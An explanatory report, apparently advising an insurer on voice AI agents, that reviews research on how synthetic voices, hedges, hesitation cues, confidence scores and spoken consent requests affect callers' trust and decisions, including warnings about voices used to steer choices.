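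Among the 298 people in the analysis, intentions to get screened did not differ significantly between the voices. Maxim and colleagues also report that the recording and the matched voice were statistically equivalent, and that a second experiment with a female assistant and 106 people gave the same result. "Equivalent" may be too strong, because the first experiment's estimate for screening intentions was compatible with anything from no difference to a modest one.

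The expert voice is the more interesting test for a designer because the script was identical. People who heard the expert voice rated the information's accuracy 4.19 out of 5, compared with 4.05 among those who heard the matched voice. The difference was significant in the paper's rank-based test, but it would not be in an ordinary comparison of averages with groups of this size. If the difference is real, the expert voice made the same information seem slightly more accurate. It did not make people more likely to say they would get screened.

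In *Talking body* (2024), Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues showed people videos of a smart speaker or a robot using one of four voices, ranging from less to more human. The voice changed how human the device seemed but not how much people trusted it. The paper also cites two meta-analyses, each combining dozens of studies, in which human-like qualities did raise trust in robots and other agents. Those analyses cover bodies, faces and behaviour as well as voices, so they don't isolate the effect of voice.

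### Steering a choice

In *Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making* (2024), Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva looked at choices instead of ratings. 50 people compared an older synthetic voice, which joins fragments of recorded speech, with two neural voices, which a machine-learning model generates. The listeners found the neural voices easier to understand, more enjoyable and better suited to suggesting meals. Another 101 people then made four choices, each between two meals. For 73 of them, the older voice described one meal in each pair and a neural voice described the other.

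These 73 people tended to pick the meal that the neural voice described. Dubiel and colleagues report a small-to-medium effect (Cramér's V of 0.27, where 0 means no association), but their test seems to have counted everyone twice, since its sample is 146, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The older voice was also much slower, at 100 words per minute compared with 150 and 180, so people may have preferred the meals they found easier to take in, regardless of how human the voice sounded.

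When asked what had influenced them, participants ranked the way the assistant presented the meals last of seven factors. They may have been right, since the effect is uncertain. But if the voice did sway them, a customer survey would not reveal it. *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (2025), a study of 36 people listening to female synthetic voices in Mandarin, also found that a voice could steer choices, and that the effects varied by voice and situation.

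Dubiel and colleagues warn that a firm could exploit this by using a more attractive voice for the option it wants to sell, or by transferring customers who want to cancel a subscription to a duller voice. A regulator can screenshot a website's bright "accept" button beside a grey "decline" one, but to detect an equivalent trick on the phone, it would need to compare recordings of the two voices.

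### A copy of the caller's own voice

Voice cloning lets a firm use a copy of each listener's own voice instead of picking one that most people like. Schanke, Burtch and Ray, in *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust*, asked 1,118 people to read a consent statement over the phone. Some of them then received a message from an AI partner in a clone of their own voice, made from that short recording. Others heard a standard male voice, read the message as text or got no message. All the participants then decided whether to play a game in which the partner could either keep all the money or roll a die that would probably reward them both.

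Overall, 75% agreed to play. The rate was highest, at 89.5%, among people who heard their own cloned voice and knew that the partner was an AI. This was significantly higher than the rate for the standard voice, although the difference weakened after correcting for multiple comparisons. In a second experiment, with 666 people, participants were more likely to trust the partner if its voice was acoustically closer to their own.

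However, the clone did no better than the text message. The standard voice may have put people off, and the clone may only have made up for that. The cloning software worked from phone recordings and produced rough speech. *Digital Lyrebirds*, the later journal article on this research, reports that the effect grows as the audio becomes clearer, so current software could well have a stronger effect. The article also reports no evidence that telling people about the AI weakened the effect.

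An AI voice may not need to be a full clone of the user's voice to gain their trust. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to trust an AI voice that sounds like us*, people in a series of online experiments rated AI voices that resembled their own as more trustworthy and likeable. A voice designed to sound average had no such advantage.

The insurer records its calls, so it already has what it would need to clone its customers' voices. Doing so would be hard to justify, because a clear voice can help a caller understand the policy, but a voice like the caller's own has no bearing on whether the answer is right. In the experiment by Schanke and colleagues, the partner always rolled the die, so trusting it was never a mistake, but callers who trust an agent that gets one policy question in five wrong will sometimes be misled.

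### Four weeks of conversation

These experiments were all brief, but *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, followed 981 adults for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice for at least five minutes a day, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. The engaging voice was more expressive, but its instructions also changed what it said, so the trial did not isolate the effect of the sound.

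Text users spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with the chatbot, compared with 5.56 for neutral-voice users and 6.16 for engaging-voice users. After adjusting for this difference, Fang and colleagues found that voice users ended the trial very slightly less lonely and very slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than text users. On a five-point scale of dependence, the coefficient was −0.11 for the engaging voice and −0.07 for the neutral one. On a four-point scale of loneliness, the coefficients were −0.03 and −0.04 respectively.

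The voices led people to talk for longer, and adjusting for time leaves out any effect of that extra use on dependence. If the coefficients are in points and minutes, each extra minute a day went with about 0.10 points more dependence. The engaging voice's extra 1.8 minutes would then add 0.18 points, more than cancelling its apparent benefit of 0.11. This assumes that longer use causes dependence, which the trial can't show because participants decided how long to talk, and those who were becoming dependent may have talked more for that reason.

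The benefits of voice also faded among heavy users. Heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less with other people and showed more signs of compulsive use than equally heavy text users. This more professional voice had the worse results, so warmth is not obviously the problem.

Loneliness fell slightly on average over the four weeks, but every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain the drop. People who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more dependent on it, though this finding was exploratory. A later trial could address these problems by using the same wording in both voices, randomly limiting how long some people use the chatbot, and including a group without one.

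### Clarity and unearned trust

There is a good case for giving an agent a warm, fluent voice. Callers have to make out a word like "excluded" before they can act on it, and the older synthetic voice in Dubiel and colleagues' study and both synthetic voices in Kühne and colleagues' were each harder to understand than the voice they were compared with. Clear speech matters most to people who have trouble hearing, are listening in a second language or can't use a screen. A voice that people like may also reach those who wouldn't otherwise listen. When Maxim and colleagues let 317 Black American adults choose a health assistant, 58% picked a Black woman and 4% a White man. Synthetic voices make it practical to offer that choice and to adapt the message to each person.

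Anuschka Schmitt, who studies information systems at the London School of Economics, argues in LSE's *How far should we trust the voice of AI?* (2025) that a natural voice can make a system seem more capable and reliable than it is. She says this is because people apply what they have learned from human conversation even when they know they are hearing a machine. She warns that in surgery or financial advice, a very human voice "may inadvertently cross an ethical line by fostering too much trust." She also notes that firms have a commercial reason to make their systems feel seamless and trustworthy.

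Schmitt bases this argument on a review of earlier research and real-world uses, not on a new experiment with right and wrong answers. The experiments on voices support it only in part. People judge some voices more favourably than others when the words are the same, but the effects on behaviour are small, inconsistent or absent, and most of the studies didn't give listeners anything false to trust. The investment games with a stingy partner come closest to testing misplaced trust, because players who trusted that partner lost money.

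The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because their predictions differ mainly on wrong answers. Suppose callers who hear a plain voice accept 85% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, like the readers in the earlier example. If a new voice only makes the answers clearer, callers might accept 92% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, because they notice more of the contradictions. If it is only more persuasive, they might accept 92% and 65%, like the listeners. Ratings of trust could rise by the same amount in either case.

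Clearer speech may help callers catch only some kinds of error. If the agent says the policy covers all leaks and then excludes slow ones, clearer speech should help callers notice the contradiction. But if it confidently gives the wrong excess (the part of a claim that the customer pays), clearer speech won't reveal the mistake to someone who doesn't know the right figure, and a better voice can make the mistake more convincing.

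### Picking a voice for the insurer

The insurer should first look for a voice that callers can understand over an ordinary phone line, and test it with older people and those who speak English as a second language. Dubiel and colleagues cite research in which people remembered information best at about 180 words per minute. That is a reasonable starting point if callers can ask the agent to slow down. Lively intonation is worth having if it marks the important words. The insurer has little reason to spend money on finding an ideal pitch.

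Voice settings that add authority without adding clarity need more care. The "expert" settings that Maxim and colleagues tried would make the agent sound equally sure about opening hours and policy exclusions, even if it is far more reliable about opening hours. Prosody could instead vary with how certain the system is. The agent should also use the same voice and speed for every option, including cancelling the policy.

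Dubiel and colleagues suggest letting users choose or adjust the voice, which would help with comprehension and accent. This would not fully protect users, because they may choose the voice they find easiest to believe. Another option is a deliberately robotic voice, but it would have to be easy to understand.

If callers trust the agent less because they have noticed its mistakes, a more trustworthy voice would hide the problem. Once the agent is running, the insurer will still be tempted to adjust the voice until callers seem happy. The acoustics review encourages this with advice to developers of financial agents that is bad for any agent that makes mistakes: "If trust declines, tweak pitch or speed gradually, then retest."

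A better test is to repeat the voice-versus-text protocol with two voices giving the same right and wrong answers. The clearest warning sign is that callers accept more wrong answers from one voice without getting any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Another is that they think an identical script is more accurate when that voice reads it. The insurer should also compare topics. The agent is often wrong about exclusions and rarely wrong about opening hours, so if a new voice raises acceptance equally for both, callers are responding to the voice and not to the agent's record. The insurer could also tell some callers that an earlier answer was wrong and see whether they become warier of the next one. If they do with one voice but not with the other, the second voice is reducing the effect of known errors on callers' trust.

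These tests need to be large because the effects are probably small. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in how often people accept wrong answers, a test would need about 1,600 wrong answers for each voice.

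## Saying aloud how sure the system is

To make a voice agent sound less sure of its doubtful answers than of its reliable ones, a designer has to estimate how likely each answer is to be right, choose words that convey roughly that likelihood to callers, and make the voice fit the words. Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately, and have studied the first two almost entirely with text rather than speech.

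### Getting an estimate from the model

A language model builds its answer from tokens (words or parts of words) and calculates a probability for each token it might use next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" can serve as the model's confidence in answer B. A firm can also estimate confidence by asking the model the same question ten times and counting how often the answers agree. The simplest method is to tell the model to state how confident it is, as a percentage, along with its answer.

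Researchers judge these estimates by two measures. To calculate the expected calibration error, they sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band. Suppose the insurer's agent gives 50 answers at 90% confidence, of which 35 are right, and 50 at 60%, of which 30 are right. The gaps are 20 points and zero, so the calibration error is 10 points, or 0.10. The other measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

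A good confidence estimate has to be calibrated and also distinguish answers that are likely to be right from those likely to be wrong. An agent that is right 80% of the time and gives 80% confidence for every answer has zero calibration error, but callers can't tell which answers to doubt.

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared ways of measuring a model's confidence on 23 versions of openly available models, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement between repeated answers and then by the models' hedges. Stated percentages were the worst calibrated and tended to be multiples of five.

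But callers do not ask multiple-choice questions, and when the researchers removed the answer options, the average token probability had a calibration error of 0.54, worse than the 0.49 for hedges. A model can word a correct answer in many ways, so the probability of its chosen words partly reflects how predictable the phrasing is.

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) used open-ended questions from three sets of factual queries. Their results for GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, show how much the method matters. Each cell gives the calibration error (lower is better), then the AUROC (higher is better).

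| Source of the confidence estimate | SimpleQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges in ordinary answers | 0.48 / 0.76 | 0.25 / 0.54 | 0.29 / 0.57 |
| Hedges after an instruction to hedge when unsure | 0.34 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.60 | 0.23 / 0.67 |
| Stated percentage | 0.29 / 0.81 | 0.32 / 0.74 | 0.33 / 0.79 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.26 / 0.73 | 0.13 / 0.71 | 0.11 / 0.81 |

Agreement between repeated answers was the best-calibrated measure on all three sets. Stated percentages were too high or too low, but they separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as agreement did, so they are more useful than their calibration suggests. If answers marked "90%" are right 65% of the time, the insurer can treat 90 as 65. This adjustment doesn't help when a score barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, as with the hedges in ordinary answers to NQ-Open.

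Training can improve a stated percentage directly. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, rewarded a model according to its stated confidence, *p*, a number from 0 to 1. A right answer earned 2*p* − *p*² and a wrong one earned −*p*². If the answer has a probability *q* of being right, the average reward is

*q*(2*p* − *p*²) − (1 − *q*)*p*² = 2*pq* − *p*² = *q*² − (*p* − *q*)².

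The average reward is highest when *p* equals *q*, so the system gains nothing by overstating its confidence. If it has a 60% chance of being right, stating a confidence of 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 1 gives only 0.20. The training cut the calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049 and raised accuracy slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. These results come from general factual questions, so the insurer would still have to check the confidence scores against its own customers' questions.

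Timing is also a problem on the phone. With a chain of programs, the firm can score a finished answer before the TTS software reads it out. A speech-to-speech model may be halfway through a sentence before anyone can score it, which is too late to begin with "I think". Guo and colleagues also trained a model to insert a marker during its reasoning when it was likely to go wrong. The marker could trigger a search of the policy before the agent speaks. Training raised the share of wrong answers that came with a marker from 38% to 59%, which still left about two in five without a warning.

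### What callers take the words to mean

Once the insurer has a score of 60%, it needs a phrase that means 60% to the caller. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled earlier studies of 115 phrases that express degrees of certainty, with an average of 336 ratings for each. On average, people took "I think" to mean 63%, "likely" 65.5%, "very likely" 85% and "almost certain" 92%.

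The average interpretation of a hedge hides a lot of disagreement. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) report that people understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Terranova and colleagues criticise software that gives each hedge a single value, such as 0.5 for "probably" and 0.7 for "likely". They instead asked native speakers for a lower and an upper limit, which were on average 23 points apart for English phrases and 29 for Hindi phrases.

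Ratings also differed between languages. Compared with speakers of most other languages, Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values to low-confidence phrases, and Japanese speakers gave lower values to high-confidence phrases. Only seven to ten people rated the phrases in each language, and a language model wrote the phrases, so some of the differences may come from the wording rather than the speakers. Still, an insurer that translates its English script word for word can't assume that listeners will hear the same degree of doubt.

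How likely people think "possible" means also depends on the topic. Ulmer and colleagues describe a study in which people thought "possible" deafness was more likely than "possible" insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. A caller might therefore hear "it's possible that the ceiling will come down" as a stronger warning than "it's possible that the paint will blister". People also hedge to be polite, especially to someone of higher status, so "You might have missed a payment" can be a tactful way of stating a fact.

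Numbers avoid some of this. Ulmer and colleagues report that speakers tend to prefer words for probabilities, while listeners tend to prefer numbers. But people who struggle with numbers may misunderstand a percentage, and a figure such as 62% suggests more precision than the system has. Listeners usually understand a round number like 60% as approximate, which suits a rough estimate.

A model that chooses its own hedges may not use them the way its listeners do. Duan and colleagues calculated the confidence each phrase should carry when GPT-4o uses it, based on how often its answers were right. "Almost certain" corresponded to 68%, compared with 92% for people, and "very likely" to 36%, compared with 85%. The individual figures are uncertain. Three phrases share a value of exactly 0.355, another three share 0.839, and "likely" scores zero, which suggests that some were based on very little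 data. Ulmer and colleagues found a similar problem in five commercial models, whose calibration errors reached 44%. In some cases, the models used more confident wording when they were wrong.

A safer approach is to calculate the score first and then pick the phrase from a short list that the insurer has tested on its callers. The insurer can also check the finished sentence with a small program like the one Tao and colleagues built, which estimates how confident it would seem to a reader. Their program scored a set of test answers in 1.3 seconds, while the language models they compared it with took around ten minutes.

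### What doubt sounds like

Those surveys used written phrases, but a caller on the phone also hears how the agent says them. People answering questions reveal how sure they are through intonation and fillers, and Brennan and Williams (1995) found in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing* that listeners pick up on this. Listeners judged a speaker to be surer when the speech was faster and the pitch fell at the end.

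Later work has added to the list of cues. *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) summarises the cues as a longer delay before answering, more pauses, slower speech, rising pitch at the end, a quieter or less steady voice, and more variable pitch.

Most of these studies recorded people who were unsure, or actors pretending to be, so several cues changed at once. Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021), in *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, avoided this by randomly varying the pitch, loudness and timing of made-up words. Twenty French speakers each heard 880 pairs and chose the version in each pair that sounded more certain. Comparing the chosen versions with the rejected ones showed that a falling pitch sounded certain, but the average pitch made no clear difference.

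In a separate session, the same people chose the version that sounded more dishonest, and they relied on nearly the same cues. Goupil and colleagues think this is because doubt and lying both take mental effort, which affects the voice. Across four studies with 115 listeners in total, they found that people respond to these cues automatically and in languages other than their own. This is a drawback for the insurer, because a caller whose claim is worth thousands of pounds may hear an agent's hesitation as evasion.

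The cues also work in synthetic speech. In *Where's the uh, hesitation?*, Kirkland, Lameris and colleagues (2022) used a synthetic Irish male voice to produce eight sentences, each beginning with "I think". They added an "uh" at the start, in the middle or not at all, and set pitch and speed each to low, medium or high, which gave 216 recordings. Thirty-five people rated them on a scale from "very hesitant" to "very confident".

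Adding an "uh" did the most to make the voice sound less confident, especially in the middle of a sentence ("I think that's the more uh, accurate version"). Slower speech and higher pitch also made it sound less confident, and the effects were largely additive. Speech speed varied only from 3.2 to 3.8 syllables a second. Kirkland and colleagues suggest that developers use fillers to make large changes in how doubtful the voice sounds, and pitch and speed to make small ones.

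Kirkland and colleagues' finding on pitch seems to contradict Goupil and colleagues, who found no clear effect of average pitch. The results probably differ because Kirkland and colleagues did not control the pitch at the end of the sentence. Some of their high-pitched recordings rose at the end, and listeners may have been reacting to the rise. A designer should therefore change the ending of a sentence before changing the pitch of the whole voice.

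Hesitation can make listeners think less of a speaker. In *Pardon my disfluency*, Kirkland, Gustafson and Székely (2023) played 20 people synthetic lectures and instructions with varying numbers of repeated words and "um"s. More repetition made the speaker seem less competent and confident. "Um"s also made the speaker seem less confident, and they made listeners less willing to learn from the speaker. Neither made the speaker seem friendlier. The clips lasted 30 to 40 seconds and contained at least four stumbles, so a single pause before a doubtful fact should lower these ratings less.

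People also tend to miss real doubt in a speaker's voice unless it is fairly obvious. Pon-Barry and Shieber (2011), in *Recognizing Uncertainty in Speech*, had 20 people choose words to complete sentences, read the sentences aloud and rate how sure they were. Five others then rated how sure they sounded. On a five-point scale, speakers rated themselves 2.6 on average, while listeners rated them 3.5. Speakers sounded more than a point surer than they felt in 41% of the 600 recordings, and more than a point less sure in only 8%. Some sounded like radio announcers even when guessing.

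### Forecasts in speech, text and charts

Sounding unsure is only useful if it changes what people do. Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does in *From Delays to Densities*. Participants ran an imaginary road maintenance company with $12,000 and decided on each of 12 evenings whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell below freezing, they lost $3,000. At a one in three chance of freezing, not salting would also lose them $1,000 on average, so they should salt whenever the chance was at least that high. They received a small real bonus based on how much of the company's money was left.

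In the first experiment, 109 people got the forecast as synthetic speech, text or a chart. The spoken and written versions gave the most likely temperature, a range with a 50% chance of being right, and the full range of possible temperatures. Each came in a plain form and a vaguer one, which added hedges such as "might" and "could potentially". The vaguer speech also had a 0.2-second pause before each number, and its numbers and hedges were slower and 5% lower in pitch.

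People who saw charts made the most rational decisions, and those who heard the forecast took the most risks. Listeners tended to wait to salt until the forecast was about half a degree Fahrenheit colder than the temperature at which salting made sense. Yet they rated the forecast highest for trust (an average of clarity, usefulness and accuracy), 9–17% above text and 6–14% above charts. People who read the forecast decided nearly as well as those who saw charts but were less confident in their decisions. Whether the forecast was plain or vague made no detectable difference.

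A second experiment, with 396 people, tested five degrees of vagueness. The spoken versions ranged from plain words in an ordinary voice to hedged words with pauses, slowly spoken numbers and a questioning rise in pitch. The degree of vagueness did not detectably change listeners' decisions, confidence or trust. Stokes and colleagues found that vaguer versions made people somewhat more cautious only when they pooled the results for speech, text and charts. Listeners again trusted the forecast more than people with charts did, but this time they did not take significantly more risks.

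The follow-up, *Voicing Uncertainty* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024), tested 218 people with six synthetic voices and added a chart without its temperature scale to the spoken and written forecasts. Listeners again took more risks, but they also salted unnecessarily more often, so speech seems to have made their decisions worse in both directions. They were still more confident in their decisions than readers were (85.5% compared with 82.4%). Trust did not differ significantly this time, and neither did decisions between the six voices.

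Together, the experiments give designers good reason to worry about reading out several numbers in a row. Most people played the recording only once, and in the follow-up very few wrote anything down. To decide well, they had to remember a temperature and two ranges, then work out the chance of frost themselves.

These findings are weaker evidence that a hesitant voice doesn't work. All the forecasts were about equally uncertain, so listeners couldn't have used the hedges and pauses to make better decisions. The cues also conflicted, because slow speech and pauses suggest doubt, while a lower pitch usually suggests confidence. Stokes and colleagues chose the lower pitch because a higher one can sound like emphasis. A better test would use a hesitant voice only for less certain forecasts and see whether listeners noticed.

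### A 60% answer, spoken four ways

Suppose the caller asks whether the policy covers a burst pipe, and the agent's best answer is yes, with 60% confidence. If the score is well calibrated, about 40 out of 100 such answers will be wrong. The agent could give this answer in four ways.

| Delivery | What the agent says | What the caller probably understands |
|---|---|---|
| Flat assertion | "Your policy covers this." | Near certainty |
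| Hedge | "I think your policy covers this." | About 63% on average, with wide variation |
| Number | "I'm about 60% sure that your policy covers this." | About 60%, if the caller is comfortable with percentages |
| Hedge with hesitant delivery | "I think your policy, uh, covers this," spoken slowly | Less than the hedge alone, by an unknown amount |

Some evidence favors the flat assertion if the aim is to persuade. *From Delays to Densities* cites studies in which hedges made arguments less convincing and authors less credible. But Ulmer and colleagues report that confident speakers lose credibility once people learn they were wrong, while trust in speakers who hedged holds up better. That loss of credibility protects callers only if they discover the errors, and people can be slow to notice confident ones. Stating every answer flatly is indefensible when 40 in 100 are wrong.

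The hedge happens to suit this score, since people take both "I think" and "likely" to mean close to 60% on average. Tao and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied more on an AI when it seemed more confident, and in which reliable expressions of doubt made them more accurate. But individual listeners interpret the same hedge differently, which can change what they do. Suppose an emergency repair tonight would cost a caller £900 if the policy doesn't cover it, and waiting for the office to open would add £300 of damage. The repair is worth booking tonight only if the chance of being covered is above two in three. A caller who takes "I think" to mean 75% will call the plumber, and one who takes it to mean 50% will wait.

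With a number, the caller can make that calculation, and at 60% waiting is clearly the better choice. The wording needs care, because a caller could easily take "there's a 60% chance of cover" to mean that the insurer will pay 60% of the bill. The forecasting experiments suggest that the system should not add a second or third figure.

The evidence indicates that people hear doubt in the hesitant version. Kirkland and colleagues measured how confident the voice sounded, but not what probability listeners gave to the answer. *From Delays to Densities* found no effect on decisions. The insurer therefore can't know whether the "uh" lowers the caller's estimate from 63% to 60% or to 30%.

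None of these studies compared all four deliveries, so the insurer would have to run that test itself. Until then, the number is the best choice for decisions that involve money, and the hedge is good enough for other decisions. The agent should say either one in a clear voice, perhaps with a short pause before the doubtful part. If it is only 60% sure, though, it should first try to improve the answer by searching the policy again or passing the question to a person.

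### Whether a deliberate "um" is dishonest

People say "um" when they are searching for a word or a fact. Text-to-speech software produces "um" the same way it produces any other word, without searching for anything, so a critic can fairly object that an agent with a scripted "um" is faking hesitation.

Listeners do read a state of mind into the sound, which strengthens the objection. In a second experiment for *Pardon my disfluency*, half of the 32 listeners heard the synthetic speaker apologise for being anxious. This group rated it as somewhat anxious, although they knew it was not a real person, and they no longer thought less of its general competence when it stumbled. A firm could exploit this by giving its agent a charming excuse for poor answers. Terranova and colleagues warn that even written hedges could blur the distinction between machine and human if they imitate people closely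 enough.

One reply is that few people would call a machine's "I think" a lie, though it has no more feeling behind it than an "um". Ulmer and colleagues argue that machines should imitate some of the ways people express doubt, because listeners already understand them. On this view, a signal of doubt is honest if it is accurate, whether or not the machine feels any doubt. An "um" would be honest if answers that contained one were wrong more often, and by about as much as callers expected. Human hesitation doesn't set a high standard here, since the correlation between how sure people felt and how sure they sounded in Pon-Barry and Shieber's recordings was only 0.42.

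If the insurer has measured the agent's confidence and the agent hesitates more when that confidence is lower, the caller learns something true about the answer. But an "um" also suggests nerves, effort, possible evasion and a human speaker, and no confidence score can justify those impressions. Saying "I'm not certain about this part" conveys the doubt without creating most of them. A pause or a slower phrase is easier to defend than an "um" because it both marks the doubtful part and gives the caller time to take it in.

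The defence of "um" as a signal of doubt fails if the agent also says it for other reasons. *Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding* (2023) describes developers adding "uh" and "um" to make an agent sound natural, and a firm might also use them to fill the silence while a database responds. The caller then can't tell whether an "um" means a doubtful answer or a slow database. Silence can also mislead, because people hear a delay before an answer as doubt. An agent that takes three seconds to fetch a correct policy number may sound less sure of it than of an instant guess. Saying "I'm looking that up" would explain the delay.

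### Hedged words in a confident voice

Adding hedges to the script without changing the voice may achieve very little. Developers train most synthetic voices on people reading aloud, which produces fluent speech without hesitation. Goupil and colleagues note that listeners can hear a voice meant to be neutral as certain, so designers can't fall back on a neutral setting. All the sentences in *Where's the uh, hesitation?* began with "I think", and the fast, low-pitched versions without an "uh" still sounded the most confident. Callers who hear "I think your policy covers this" in that voice may take "I think" as politeness.

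A voice can also make an agent sound less sure than it is. If the developer makes the voice rise at the end of every sentence to sound friendly, the agent may seem unsure even when it gives simple facts such as opening hours.

### Hedging everything

A cautious firm may be tempted to have its system say "I think" before every answer, because the phrase is easy to add and gives the firm some protection from blame when an answer is wrong. Ulmer and colleagues point out that people also hedge to protect themselves from blame.

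Suppose the insurer's agent answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. If it says "I think" every time, callers will put its accuracy at about 63%, which is 17 points too low, and they won't know which 20 answers are wrong. Now suppose it uses a confidence score to decide when to hedge. It states 60 answers plainly, of which 56 are right, and says "I think" before the other 40, of which 24 are right. The agent is no more accurate than before, but 16 of its 20 errors now come with a warning, and the 63% accuracy that callers infer from "I think" is close to the 60% of hedged answers that are right. A fixed warning at the start of every call, like hedging every answer, doesn't show callers which answers are more likely to be wrong.

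An instruction to "hedge when unsure" may not produce this division. On NQ-Open, it raised GPT-5-mini's AUROC only from 0.54 to 0.60. The insurer should test the agent on questions with known answers and compare how often it hedges when it is right and when it is wrong. If the two rates are similar, the hedges don't indicate whether an answer is correct.

It should then test how the answers sound as well as how they are worded. It can add answers with scores of 60% and 95% to the voice-versus-text test, in which people estimate how likely each answer is to be right. If listeners give the 60% answers higher estimates than readers do, the voice is making those answers seem more certain than the words alone do.

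## Speaking caveats, sources and consent requests

On a website, a visitor who doesn't need the small print can ignore it. On the phone, every caller has to sit through it. Suppose a pharmacy's voice agent ends each answer with this caveat:

> "Please note that I can make mistakes. This information is for general guidance only and is not a substitute for professional medical advice, diagnosis or treatment. Always consult a qualified doctor or pharmacist before you start taking any new medicine."

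At 150 words a minute, a 40-word caveat takes 16 seconds to speak, so a caller who hears it with each of four answers spends more than a minute listening to it. The caller can't skim it to see whether any of it matters. A firm that finds this too slow can read the caveat faster, shorten it, or move it to a website or a text message.

### Asking for permission aloud

Consent requests are especially awkward to speak because people need the details to know what they are agreeing to. Voice assistants have usually sent these requests to a phone app, but Amazon now lets developers make them aloud through Alexa. A user who doesn't answer within eight seconds has to go to the app.

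Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues (2025) report two studies of consent requests with UK participants in *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation*. They preregistered both studies, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. In the first, 343 people read or heard a request from an imaginary voice app for booking rides, keeping fit or finding recipes.

In its mildest request, the ride app asked for a pick-up address and first name, which it would use only for the current service, share with nobody and delete afterwards. In the middle version, it asked for a phone number instead of a name, and could also use the data for special offers, share it with European companies and store it for six months. In the most intrusive version, it asked for credit card details, which it could share worldwide, keep for ten years and use for anything "deemed helpful".

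People rated how likely they were to accept each request, from 0 to 100. Readers and listeners both became much less willing as the requests became more intrusive, so listeners took in at least the gist. But listeners were significantly less willing than readers to accept the middle request. A rough estimate from the published test statistics, assuming equal group sizes, is that a randomly chosen reader was more willing than a randomly chosen listener about 64% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The figures for the mildest and most intrusive requests were about 61% and 55%, but neither difference was significant after correction for multiple tests.

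Leschanowsky and colleagues suggest that spoken requests are harder to process, but readers and listeners in their study did not differ significantly in how clear or understandable they rated the requests. However, people can think they have understood a request when they haven't. In both groups, some people asked how long the app would keep their data just after being told that it would delete the data immediately. Listeners may also have been wary because spoken requests were new to them or because they disliked the synthetic voice. One listener wrote that the voice "did not fill me with confidence at all".

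Some people who heard the two more intrusive requests wanted written text or a link. This suggests using speech for simple permissions and offering a written version of requests that involve third parties or long-term storage. Only 28% of listeners and 30% of readers thought the most intrusive request contained enough information, so voice was not the only problem.

The second study tested whether a firm could steer people's choices by speeding up a single word. All 594 participants heard a request from the fitness app ending in "Please choose Decline or Accept". For some, one of the two words was 20% faster than normal. The researchers expected the rushed option to stand out less, so rushing "Decline" would raise acceptance and rushing "Accept" would lower it.

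| Share of people who accepted | Mildest request | Middle request | Most intrusive request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both words at normal speed | 87.3% | 39.7% | 25.0% |
| "Decline" 20% faster | 89.2% | 44.3% | 31.8% |
| "Accept" 20% faster | 93.8% | 55.8% | 23.3% |

At each level of intrusiveness, the differences between the three versions were not significant. Acceptance rose most when "Accept" was rushed in the middle request, the opposite of what the researchers predicted. When they combined the two altered versions, acceptance was significantly higher than with the normal one (p = 0.047). But they chose this comparison after looking at the results, so it is weak evidence, and they advise caution. The content of the request had a much larger effect. At normal speed, acceptance was 62 points lower for the most intrusive request than for the mildest.

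If altering the speed of the words does influence people's choices, complaints are unlikely to reveal it. People who heard an altered version did not regret their choice more than people who heard the unaltered one, or say that the speed had influenced them more.

Both studies were easier for participants than a real call would be. They could replay the recording, take their time and click a button, and they had no app to install. A caller with a flooded kitchen and eight seconds to reply might agree just to get on with the call.

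If the insurer wants permission to share the claim with a repair firm, the agent should say what it will share, with whom and for how long, then offer the choices to accept or refuse at the same speed. Leschanowsky and colleagues suggest a pause between the choices. For more serious requests, they suggest repeating what the person is agreeing to and asking for a full phrase, such as "I accept the presented terms", instead of "yes". They warn that too much of this could frustrate people. The insurer should also treat silence as a refusal.

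### Reading risks quickly

Advertisers often speed up disclaimers to save time. Herbst, Finkel and colleagues (2012), in *On the Dangers of Pulling a Fast One*, played 73 students an advertisement for an invented wireless headset. The advertisement ended with a 15-word warning that the headset emitted radiation, which studies had not conclusively shown to be harmless. The warning lasted about seven seconds in one version and four in the other, or roughly 130 and 225 words a minute.

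Beforehand, some students learned that the brand was trustworthy, some that it was untrustworthy, and some nothing about its trustworthiness. Those with no reason to trust it were less interested in buying the headset after the fast warning, scoring 1.74 out of 7 compared with 2.97 after the slower one. For those who thought the brand trustworthy, speed made no significant difference (3.77 and 3.00). In a second experiment, a fast disclaimer put people off an unfamiliar brand even when the disclaimer contained good news about the product. They seem to have taken the speed as a sign that the advertiser had something to hide.

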